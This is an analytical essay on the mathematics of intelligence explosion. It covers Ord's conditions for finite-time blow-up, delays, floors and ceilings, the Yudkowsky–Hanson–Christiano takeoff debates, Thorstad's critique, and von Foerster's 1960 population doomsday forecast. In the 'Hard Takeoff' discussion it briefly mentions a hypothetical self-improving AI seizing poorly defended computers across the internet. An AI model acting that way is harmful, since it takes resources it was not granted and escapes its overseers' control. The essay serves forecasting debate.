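Doubling time depends on both generation time and how much each round achieves. Ord notes that a loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds, although their generation times differ. A technology that squares its level once a year might go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so its doubling time halves every year and approaches zero. Yet its level always stays finite, because the doubling time halves only once a year rather than with every doubling, as it does under hyperbolic growth.

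### When the rounds get shorter

Rounds may also shrink as the technology improves. Ord writes T(n) for the length of the nth round and calls the combination of a growth rule and a list of round lengths a "time-embedded difference equation". His theorem is that capability reaches infinity by a finite date exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The round lengths T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition.
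- Capability passes every finite level if the rounds continue forever. He calls this boundlessness.

The proof needs no calculation. If the round lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and finitely many finite gains have a finite sum. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many rounds will not take it past that bound. If the round lengths have a finite sum and capability has no upper bound, capability passes any given level after finitely many rounds, all of which finish before the date when the round lengths reach their total.

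Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The sum of 1/n grows without limit, though very slowly, so A never reaches infinity in finite time despite its enormous gains. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is now finite, about 100.6 units, and A reaches infinity within it because its gains, though tiny and shrinking, add up without limit.

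An observer may learn little from whether a process has a singularity. If the unit of time is a year, the process with enormous gains, starting from 1, takes four rounds, or 25 months, to reach a number with 620 digits. The process that blows up, starting from 0, takes about 64 years to reach 100, and it reaches 1,000 less than two days before it becomes infinite. By the time it reaches 100, each round takes far less time than light takes to cross a proton. The process without the singularity would be much more alarming to live through. Ord acknowledges that his classification relies on what happens as time or capability goes to infinity, and he can only hope that divisions which are natural there remain useful over a finite range.

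Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if they shorten fast enough, and the threshold involves the same nested logarithms as the one for smooth growth laws. In the case of Yudkowsky's uploads, this is because a round that takes a fixed amount of subjective time takes 1/s as much calendar time on machines of speed s, so adding up the round lengths is a discrete version of the blow-up integral. By Ord's account, Moravec reached the threshold by adding up generation times, and found that the nth generation of machines must be faster than the first by a factor of more than n log n log log n, and so on, so a factor of n² is enough but a factor of n is not.

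The equation dy/dt = e^y therefore passes Ord's test, but only because in Yudkowsky's story the whole loop speeds up along with the chips, so no part of it has a minimum duration.

Ord concludes that a singularity depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds, not on increasing the gain from each one. This is mathematically correct, but in the upload story the gain from one round is what shortens the next, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

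### A fixed delay

Hundreds of teams may release small improvements every day, so research does not really proceed in separate rounds. Their overlapping work makes progress more continuous, but it doesn't shorten the feedback loop if each improvement still takes a year to affect the people or programs that will make the next one.

A delay equation describes this case. For the uploads it reads

dy/dt = e^(y(t − T)),

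which means that at time t they run on machines designed a time T earlier. One can solve it in stretches of length T, a procedure known as the method of steps. Let T be 26 months, and count time in units of that length. Suppose that the uploads run at human speed until the first of their own machines arrives.

1. From t = 0 to t = 1, dy/dt = 1, so y = t.
2. From t = 1 to t = 2, the delayed value of y is t − 1. So dy/dt = e^(t−1), which gives y = e^(t−1).
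3. From t = 2 to t = 3, the delayed value is e^(t−2), so dy/dt is e raised to that power, and so on.

Solving the equation on each stretch only requires finding the area under a curve already known from the previous stretch. That curve is finite, so the area is finite and the solution continues into the next stretch. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) notes that this method is especially simple when, as here, the rate depends only on the delayed value.

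Without the delay, the uploads' speed becomes infinite after 26 months. With the delay, their speed is still 1 after 26 months, 2.7 after 52, 15 after 78 and about 8,400 after 104, and after 130 months it has more than 300 digits. If the delay shrinks, a singularity becomes possible again, but according to Ord only if the delay falls to zero quickly enough.

A minimum delay protects against blow-up, but a long average delay does not. Ichida studies equations in which growth depends on a weighted total of all past values, with weights that fade exponentially for older values. One example is du/dt = v², where v is such a total of past values of u. It blows up in finite time however slowly the weights fade, because the most recent values always carry some weight. An industry whose improvements take ten years on average to feed back could still follow such an equation if a small part of the feedback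 were immediate and that part had no upper limit.

Delay can even cause a blow-up. *Delay-induced blow-up in a limit-cycle oscillation model* (2018) gives a simple oscillating system that stays finite without a delay and goes to infinity with one. The equation dy/dt = y² − y³ shows more simply how this might happen. Without a delay, the y³ term restrains growth and y settles at 1. Suppose instead that this term depends on the value of y three time units earlier, and that y has been one half until now. Then y reaches infinity after about two and a half units, before the restraining term has started to increase. So the reassuring result about fixed delays applies when the delay affects the term that drives growth, but the conclusion can reverse when the delay affects the term that restrains it.

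### A floor of one week

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The feedback loops that could improve AI range in length from seconds to decades. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, might take decades. Developing better methods for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, takes months. A scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions, could be redesigned in seconds. But a very short loop changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A fixed model that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably improve for a while and then stop. This is also the best answer to the worry that feedback could be immediate. Some of it may well be, but it would have to keep producing gains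 without help from the slower loops.

To see what a floor does, return to the uploads who change machines only when a doubling is complete. Their doublings take 78 weeks, 39 weeks, 19.5 weeks and so on, and reach infinity at week 156. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than one week, because somebody has to make and test the new chips. The first seven doublings are unaffected. They take about 155 weeks in all, and the seventh lasts a little over a week. From then on there is one doubling every week. The table shows the number of weeks needed to reach various speeds with this floor and with some others:

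| Speed (start = 1) | No floor | Floor of 1 week | Floor of 4 weeks | Floor of 26 weeks | No feedback (78 weeks each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 154.8 | 154.8 | 159.1 | 247 | 546 |
| 1,024 | 155.8 | 157.8 | 171.1 | 325 | 780 |
| about 1 million | 156.0 | 167.8 | 211.1 | 585 | 1,560 |
| about 1 billion | 156.0 | 177.8 | 251.1 | 845 | 2,340 |

The one-week floor keeps speed finite, but it delays a billionfold speed-up by only 22 weeks. In the first year after the floor takes effect, speed rises by a factor of 4.5 quadrillion. A half-year floor makes a much more noticeable difference, but the uploads still reach a millionfold speed-up in about 11 years, while human engineers would have needed 30.

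Growth after the floor is exponential only if each round multiplies speed by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would be linear, and if each round multiplied speed by more than the last, growth would still be faster than exponential. The example keeps the gain at one doubling per round, which seems stranger as the uploads speed up. At a billion times human speed, they live through some 20 million years between doublings. They might use that time to plan a much larger improvement for each batch of chips, or they might think of everything useful in the first few thousand years and then have to wait for test results, in which case one doubling a week is optimistic.

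Because so much depends on the length of the loop, Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. He singles out pretraining and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

### A ten-year stall

The floor is measured in calendar time. An obstacle that enough work can overcome behaves very differently, and Yudkowsky gives an example in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Suppose that with human engineers, Moore's law would have stopped in 2020 and the next doubling would have come only in 2030, after a hard-won breakthrough. What would happen to uploads who moved onto the engineers' chips at the end of 2008?

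They reach the year 2020 of their own history after 12 subjective years of work. Chip speed has doubled eight times by then, making their chips 256 times as fast as in 2008, and the calendar date is early 2011. During the stall, the research curve R is flat, so speed stays at 256 times the 2008 level and subjective time grows linearly with calendar time. Ten subjective years pass in 10/256 of a calendar year, or about two weeks.

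On the smooth equation, the uploads would have been three days from blow-up when the stall began. The stall delays the blow-up by two weeks and changes nothing else. If the same obstacle had appeared on the first day, when the uploads ran at human speed, the delay would have been ten calendar years. An obstacle that takes a given amount of thinking to overcome causes a shorter calendar delay the later it appears. If the uploads instead had to wait ten calendar years for something outside the computers, they would experience the wait as 2,560 years.

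A stall can also be permanent. In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky says that a process of this kind can get stuck for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded. But a limit on the speed of the chips does not limit the total work done on them. If speed never rose above 256, the uploads would still do 256 years of research every calendar year, and could keep making discoveries in medicine or mathematics even though none of them made the uploads faster.

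### How high are the physical limits?

Yudkowsky thinks the ultimate physical limits on computation are still a long way off. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) calculates some of them. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a physical system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter that time is. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a one-kilogram laptop with all its mass available as energy, the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the limit, because each would run correspondingly slower.

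Lloyd does not expect anyone to build this machine. With its memory in full use, its interior would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and removing its errors alone could take as much power as the Sun puts out. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations per second.

These limits apply to the total number of operations, while the uploads' equation describes how fast one mind can think. The speed of light roughly limits how fast that can be. Light travels about three million times faster than signals in the fastest nerve fibres, which move at around 100 metres per second. An upload on brain-sized hardware could therefore exchange signals across its whole width at most about three million times as fast as a person does, though a smaller machine could do better. Under the smooth equation, uploads reach three million times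 human speed 23 seconds before the blow-up, after about 32 years of work.

So the known physical limits would rule out almost none of the model's timeline. The one-week floor takes effect much earlier, at a speed of 128. The uploads would then need another 14 or 15 weeks to reach a speed of three million.

Ord lists several ceilings that an AI might hit before reaching the limits of physics. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network far worse than the best program for the same hardware. Some knowledge is missing from any available training data. Energy is also limited, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion to the others would be slow. An explosion might also stall early because of flaws in the AI that started it. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, could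 lose a game stacked against it, and could not predict every chaotic system. Ord complains that people discussing runaway self-improvement sometimes assume it stops only at perfection, and then describe the result as if it were omniscient.

### How a ceiling bends the curve

The standard way to give exponential growth a ceiling is to subtract a small term from the growth law:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

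When A is far below K, the subtracted term hardly matters and growth is exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth levels off, giving an S-shaped curve. Ord proposes the same treatment for faster growth, with a damping term g(A) that starts near zero and eventually equals f(A). He suggests that g might represent the shrinking room for improvement in a nearly perfect system, or the strain of managing a system that has become very large and complicated, which could stop growth well short of perfection.

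For the uploads, one suitable law is ds/dt = s²(1 − s/K), with time again in units of 26 months. Let the ceiling K be a million times human speed. When the damped solution reaches 1,000, it is less than 1 percent below the undamped hyperbola. At 10,000 it is about 9 percent below, less than two hours before the hyperbola becomes infinite. It reaches half the ceiling about 13 minutes after that date and is within 1 percent of the ceiling some six minutes later. The undamped model is thus nearly exact over a thousandfold range, and its date is right to within a quarter of an hour. Early data would not reveal the ceiling, because a measurement error of 1 percent is enough to hide it until the last day.

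The computer scientist Ed Felten rejects the idea of a literal singularity in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect one and that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. He does not appeal to physical limits. In a follow-up for the center, he treats faster-than-exponential growth as ruled out and considers only slower growth.

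That last step does not follow. If each round takes a fixed time, growth can still far outpace any exponential without reaching a singularity, and Felten himself says in the first post that such growth need not end in one. Ord's theorem would have given him a stronger case against a literal infinity, but it would not have helped him rule out an explosion.

Paul Christiano replied in the comments under Felten's first post that growth has accelerated before, with world population growth rising from 0.001 percent a year to 1 percent. He agreed that the acceleration must stop somewhere. For him the open question was how much room is left, and whether the economy might reach growth of 10 or 100 percent a year before it hits the limits. He thought most people would call that a singularity even though nothing became infinite. This seems the right way to frame the disagreement, because everyone involved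 already accepts that a ceiling makes the equation fail eventually. The important question is how far the present level is from the ceiling, which an argument about infinity cannot establish.

### Four phases

Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into one story, which he considers quite plausible. It assumes that each round improves the technology by a constant percentage, and he numbers the phases from zero:

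- Phase 0 is slow exponential growth, at the pace of human research.
- In phase 1, AI does more and more of the work, the generation time falls, and the growth rate climbs.
- In phase 2, the generation time has reached its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster.
- In phase 3, capability approaches a ceiling and the curve levels off.

The example with the one-week floor follows this pattern. Speed doubles every 78 weeks before the switch, and the acceleration then lasts about 155 weeks. With a hard ceiling at a billion times the starting speed, the fast exponential lasts 23 weeks, so the climb from the switch to the ceiling takes less than three and a half years.

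Only phase 1 looks like a blow-up, and it may not cover much of the total progress. In this example it accounts for seven of the thirty doublings, and with a floor of 26 weeks it accounts for two. As long as each round brings one doubling, phase 1 can multiply speed only by about as much as the generation time can shrink. Ord defends blow-up models by arguing that they might fit over many orders of magnitude before they fail. With one doubling per round, that would require generation times to fall by many orders of magnitude too, and a fall from eighteen months to one week is less than two orders of magnitude. If each round instead achieves more than the last, growth could keep accelerating after the generation time reaches its floor, though never to infinity.

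The acceleration may also not happen. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord says that progress might level off because of growing complexity or fundamental limits, even if AI could replace all human research skills. He still regards a temporary speed-up as dangerous. If five years of progress arrived in one, society could miss the chance to learn what to regulate from the failures of weaker systems. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each calendar year would bring a decade of progress.

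## Must self-feeding growth either fizzle or explode?

An AI that improves itself might stall, run away, or improve at a steady pace that people can follow. In December 2008, Yudkowsky argued in two posts, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", that steady improvement is very unlikely. He wrote them just before the post about uploads, and both appear in the collected debate of Yudkowsky and Hanson. His argument concerns an AI that rewrites its own algorithms, so it does not depend on Moore's law.

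### Folding the chain

The argument has six steps:

1. Evolution improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. It applied fairly constant pressure and had no foresight, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it.
2. Human brains then stayed much the same, while technology grew exponentially or a little faster. Discoveries such as farming and the scientific method helped people to make more discoveries.
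3. None of those discoveries changed the brain's own circuits. Evolution shaped brains, brains produced knowledge, and knowledge led to products, but the products did not redesign the brains.
4. An AI can close this chain. Suppose it writes a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and its own memory uses the old one. It can then install the new one in itself.
5. Once the chain is closed, the output of the last process sets the speed of the first. Small advantages and small shortfalls both compound.
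6. Improvement therefore either dies out quickly or explodes. Progress at a pace familiar to humans would need a law of diminishing returns that cancels the feedback almost exactly, which Yudkowsky calls an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole".

Yudkowsky's example of self-improvement that died out is EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It revised its own rules of thumb, and the revised rules produced a few more revisions before the process stopped. He expects any early AI to stall in the same way unless its programmers keep improving it. At some level, he argues, the AI's own improvements become large enough to lead to others, and "foom" follows within weeks or hours.

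The first step is meant to show that no barrier lies near the human level. If evolution, a blind process, met no diminishing returns on the way to human brains, it would be odd for an insightful designer to meet them at exactly that point. Yudkowsky admits that this argument could fail if the curves all change just past the part we know, or if intelligent design faces diminishing returns where evolution did not.

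"Hard Takeoff" adds some reasons to expect sudden jumps. For example, an AI that has planned fifty years' worth of changes to itself might take over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years instead of fifty.

Although he discussed differential equations, Yudkowsky did not believe that any mathematics could predict the path of a hard takeoff quantitatively. Real progress includes jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and feedback amplifies every irregularity. Phil Goetz, a commenter on both posts, asked how someone who could not make quantitative predictions could know that the middle outcome was improbable. Yudkowsky replied that an astronomer may not know exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go, but can still estimate the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth.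 This answer is fair, provided that someone can also estimate how narrow the range of conditions for the middle outcome is.

### How wide is the keyhole?

The power laws dA/dt = kA^p offer a simple way to measure it. For p below 1, the solution is

A = (A0^(1 − p) + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p)),

which eventually grows like t raised to the power 1/(1 − p). That is t² for p = 0.5 and t^10 for p = 0.9. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. If A starts at 1 and initially grows by 4 percent a year, the results are as follows:

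| Feedback exponent p | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 years | 12,800 years | 25,575 years |
| 0.5 | 20.7 years | 469 years | 1,550 years |
| 0.9 | 17.9 years | 33 years | 250 years |
| 1 | 17.3 years | 17.3 years | 173 years |
| 1.1 | 16.7 years | 9 years | 125 years |
| 2 | 12.5 years | 9 days | 25 years |

None of the cases in the table fizzles. Every p between 0 and 1 gives steady polynomial growth without a ceiling, and only pure exponential growth requires an exact value, p = 1. Moving p from just below 1 to just above it makes little difference at first, since a thousandfold gain takes 250 years in the first case and 125 years in the second.

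Growth can die out only if the law contains something else, such as a limited stock of possible improvements or a steady loss. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, which has a steady loss because every neutron soon escapes or gets absorbed. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one.

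A growth law with a loss can have just the property that Yudkowsky describes. Take

dA/dt = A² − A.

If A starts below 1, it shrinks towards zero. If it starts at 1.1, it reaches infinity after 2.4 units of time. To put off the explosion for 10 units, A would have to start less than 0.00005 above 1. The middle outcome does need exact tuning here. A page from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy makes a similar point about the world economy, that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and may implode as well as explode.

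The range of conditions under which growth neither fizzles nor explodes therefore depends on whether self-improvement has a loss term. It is hard to see what that would be for software, since an AI that fails to find an improvement keeps the code it already has. Yudkowsky suggests another kind of threshold, a minimum level of competence, with the example that mice would probably do no better than chance at modifying mice. Such a minimum would explain why weak systems stall, but it would not show that systems just above it improve quickly.

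By 2013 Yudkowsky had softened the claim. He still expected any self-improving mind without outside help to hit a bottleneck or break through, but wrote that the border between these outcomes "need not be wide". Minds on the border would make slow, steady progress and drift towards the explosion. Their progress would speed up only if returns rise with ability, which is disputed.

### Gradual by whose clock?

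The table classifies laws by the shape of the curve, but Yudkowsky may have meant the speed of growth relative to human timescales. In the discussion under "Hard Takeoff", he explained the dichotomy as a claim that AI would miss "the human timescale keyhole", moving either so slowly that it seemed stuck or so fast that nobody could react. He compared this to temperature, saying that most places in the universe are far too hot or too cold to live in, and that people find this surprising only because they live on Earth.

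On this reading, the constant k matters as much as the exponent p. If p is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a minute, growth is only polynomial and each doubling takes longer than the last, but the thousandfold gain still takes only an hour and a quarter. If p is 2 and the first doubling takes a century, the solution reaches infinity, but only after 200 years.

Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear pile also shows that a process can cross a threshold without moving fast. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was slow because a small share of the neutrons came from the later decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

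If we knew only that the doubling time lay between one second and ten thousand years, and every factor of ten were equally likely, the chance that it fell on a human timescale, between one and thirty years, would be about 13 percent. Such a doubling time would be unlikely but not extraordinary.

Goetz replied that the AI would at first be tied to the human timescale, because humans would be improving it, possibly for many years. After that, it would still depend for a time on the human economy to make its parts. A process that starts at human speed and accelerates smoothly has to pass through human-scale doubling times. With p = 2, the time left before blow-up is always twice the length of the next doubling. With p = 1.1, it is about fifteen times as long.

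Yudkowsky could answer that progress will jump past this stage. He expected a discontinuity once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it. Goetz thought the wait for such an AI might give people years or decades of warning. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky allows that going from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take months or years, or only days or seconds.

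### When ideas get harder to find

Goetz also objected that knowledge helps produce more knowledge only while it spreads into new fields. Anyone who keeps working on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, gets logarithmic returns and needs exponentially growing resources to maintain the same output. The same would apply to an AI that studied only how to improve itself.

If capability A is the logarithm of accumulated research, and research accumulates at the rate A, then capability starting from 1 reaches 10 after about 2,500 units of time and 20 after about 26 million. It never stops growing, but anyone watching would say it had fizzled. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes a similar "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that invests work w gains log(w), reinvests the gain to reach log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000, the series goes from 6.908 to 6.915 and then barely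 moves. It levels off because the AI invests the original work only once; if the AI kept working, its capability would grow more and more slowly but without a ceiling.

Michael Vassar, another commenter, replied that chips do not fit Goetz's description, because the number of features on a chip has doubled faster than the resources going into chipmaking. Vassar also noted that chess programs need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in rating, while humans seem to improve roughly in proportion to practice. Yudkowsky attributed this difference to programs searching through raw moves while people learn the regularities of the game. Logarithmic returns may therefore result more from a crude method than from the subject it is applied to.

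Goetz's other complaint was that the argument works only if the process contains no negative feedback. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, and for a reason why the AI would not simply remove it. The example he could think of was bureaucracy that grows whenever times are good, which seemed to him peculiar to humans. Goetz answered that more capable societies also sustain more complicated problems, so their members are still not quite clever enough for the world they have built. The same could happen inside an AI as its design became more complex.

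The philosopher David Thorstad has developed the point about diminishing returns furthest. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and only a huge increase in spending kept Moore's law going. Thorstad argues that returns diminish because of the nature of the problems, so they will diminish for artificial researchers too.

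That seems right, but an explosion requires only that the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. In Thorstad's chip example, the effort needed rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Over the same period, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so the effort grew roughly a fifth as fast. If chips kept getting harder to improve at that rate, the feedback exponent for Yudkowsky's uploads would fall from 2 to about 1.8, and their blow-up would come after 32 months instead of 26.

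This calculation does not address Thorstad's second argument. He argues that an intelligence explosion needs high growth to last through many orders of magnitude, and that evidence from one stretch of a curve cannot establish this. He directs the argument at Chalmers, who claims that smarter designers build proportionally smarter systems and cites the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person designs. But Turing worked when the easy discoveries were still available, and many of his equally intelligent contemporaries designed no computers.

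Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution is also local. The 2013 paper makes it more precise with an argument about energy. If a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy, a species that gains little from more thinking should evolve a smaller brain. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must still have been worthwhile. This is good evidence against sharply diminishing returns up to the human level, but it doesn't show much about returns beyond that level.

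Harris (2024) posted a summary of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. In reply, Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI pointed out that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most human work and money can buy more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can offset them by assuming faster growth elsewhere. He said they were one of five reasons for doubt, which defenders of an explosion needed strong arguments to overcome.

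Another of the five is that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of the whole process. If a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast. A reader of Harris's summary objected that researchers can often work around a shortage, for example by designing algorithms that need less data when data run out. If the limit does hold for the uploads, their chips would end up doubling every 1.8 months instead of every 18. That growth would be fast, but it would be exponential, so it would neither fizzle nor blow up.

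### Which curves may one extend?

Hanson's more basic objection was that whether a self-rewriting AI looks new, or like another case of growth enabling further growth, depends on the abstractions used to describe it. New abstractions are easy to invent, and in "Test Near, Apply Far" Hanson argued that people should first show that such abstractions are useful on familiar subjects, where they can be checked. By that standard, a theory built on levels of cognition and their feedback had not been tested enough to justify using it to predict something as remote as superintelligence.

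Yudkowsky replied that we cannot predict what the feedback loop will do from a description too coarse to include it. He later supported this with the economist Robert Lucas's argument, known as the Lucas critique. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted when the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Lucas concluded that predicting what happens under new conditions requires a model of the causes of the observed relationship.

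Yudkowsky asked Ray Kurzweil why his graph continued Moore's law unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil suggested, on the spot, that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. This is the fine-tuned cancellation that Yudkowsky argues is improbable, and Kurzweil gave no reason to expect it.

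Another criticism is that equations like these mean little until someone defines their variables. Goetz wanted to see them "worked out with specific numbers". A later reader of "Hard Takeoff" noted that in dy/dt = my the constant m can take any value, so the equation cannot distinguish fast growth from slow until someone estimates m. In Yudkowsky's paper, an imagined critic similarly asks who has ever measured the "difficulty" of improving a chip. Yudkowsky replies that minds running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be absurd to expect them still to need eighteen months for the next generation of chips.

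This reply is a good argument that progress would speed up, but it doesn't establish the shape of the curve. As with chess ratings, whether growth counts as polynomial or exponential depends on the choice of scale. Whether growth blows up in finite time depends less on the scale, but growth that passes every level without blowing up includes everything from logarithms to triple exponentials. If we learned that AI progress was of this kind, we would still know almost nothing about how fast to expect it to improve.

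The 2013 paper also weakens the keyhole argument, though Yudkowsky does not mention this. It lists processes with very different growth curves, from chess programs to world output, and concludes that no single rule governs them. It then warns against treating AI's growth curve as a random draw from the possible curves. Inferring that a soft takeoff is unlikely because the keyhole is narrow comes close to treating the curve that way.

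Yudkowsky replaces the old question with a more empirical one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability an AI gains by working to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. In his account, low returns give the fizzle, very high and quick returns give the explosion, and returns just high enough to sustain growth give an "intelligence combustion". In this last case, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, the world economy speeds up until its doubling time is between a month and a year. Yudkowsky still favoured the explosion, but he proposed that each side write down its assumed returns and check them against history.

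### Explosive but visible in advance

Paul Christiano accepts that growth may be hyperbolic but rejects the idea of a sudden foom. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version, which will already transform the world. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

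Hyperbolic growth passes this test easily. If output follows 1/(C − t), the four-year doubling starts eight years before the blow-up and ends four years before it, and the one-year doubling starts two years before it. The same order holds for any dA/dt = kA^p with p above 1 and up to 3, as long as growth starts slowly enough and has no sudden jumps.

Even a "slow" takeoff leaves little time at the end. A comment on Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* sketches a path in which output doubles in the ten years to 2035, then in five years, then two, then one and a half, with the last doubling complete by June 2043. The starting date is a guess and could be decades later. Christiano once suggested that the efficiency of AI research might double every six months when AI did most of the work. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them together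 would take a year. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but still dangerous to ski down.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021. According to the introduction to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano expected AI to change the world and speed up its economy before human-level AI arrived, while Yudkowsky expected a phase change. Yudkowsky based his view partly on the gap between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same anatomy but whose achievements are very different. Perhaps general intelligence becomes far more powerful once a last component is added. In "Hard Takeoff" he called this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages had been separate long enough for many smaller changes to add up.

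Christiano is not certain either, and gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Since the two men disagree mainly about the years before the explosion, those years could provide evidence for one view over the other. If the world economy doubled in four years, growing by about 19 percent a year, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's view.

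## Have singularities fitted to historical data come true?

Forecasters were fitting blow-up curves to human history long before anyone applied them to AI. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published the best known of these forecasts in *Science* in November 1960. They predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now arrived. They wrote that technology would keep everyone fed, but that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

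### A population that plays as a team

In most biological models, a population's growth rate falls as numbers rise, because animals compete for food. The result is an S-shaped curve, which describes fruit flies in a milk bottle quite well. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that a species able to communicate might behave in the opposite way. People form coalitions, and in the limit humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition could be better at warding off famine and disease, so the growth rate would rise with the population N. They wrote the growth rate as a power of N and left the data to determine which power:

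dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k), with the solution N = K/(C − t)^k.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that minimized the squared errors:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7 percent. The paper assumed that the growth rate depended only weakly on N, but a k so close to 1 means the two were nearly proportional. The feedback exponent p is therefore about 2, the same as for the speed of Yudkowsky's uploads, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

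The fitted date, 2026.87, had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, giving a range from 2021 to 2032. Its two decimal places specify a date only to within about four days. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the choice of day a joke in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

The paper also argued that the method was reliable. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Its other arguments were that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and through several revolutions, so it could presumably do so for three more, and that the forecast extended the record by only 4 percent. The 4 percent is measured in calendar years, but the fitted population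 doubles infinitely many times in that span, so measured in doublings the extrapolation was far longer than the record.

Extrapolated backwards, the formula gives a plausible population of 200,000 a million years ago. It also puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, as the paper itself notes.

### Right for thirty years

The table compares the formula with world population, in billions. The figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

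| Year | Formula | Actual or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

One day before the end, the formula gives 62 trillion people, with a little over two square metres of land each.

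The forecast did well for three decades and, if anything, underestimated the population. Stuart Umpleby, who keeps a web page on the equation, lists a 1975 article in *Science* on whether doomsday was on target, and one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast began to lose accuracy around 1993.

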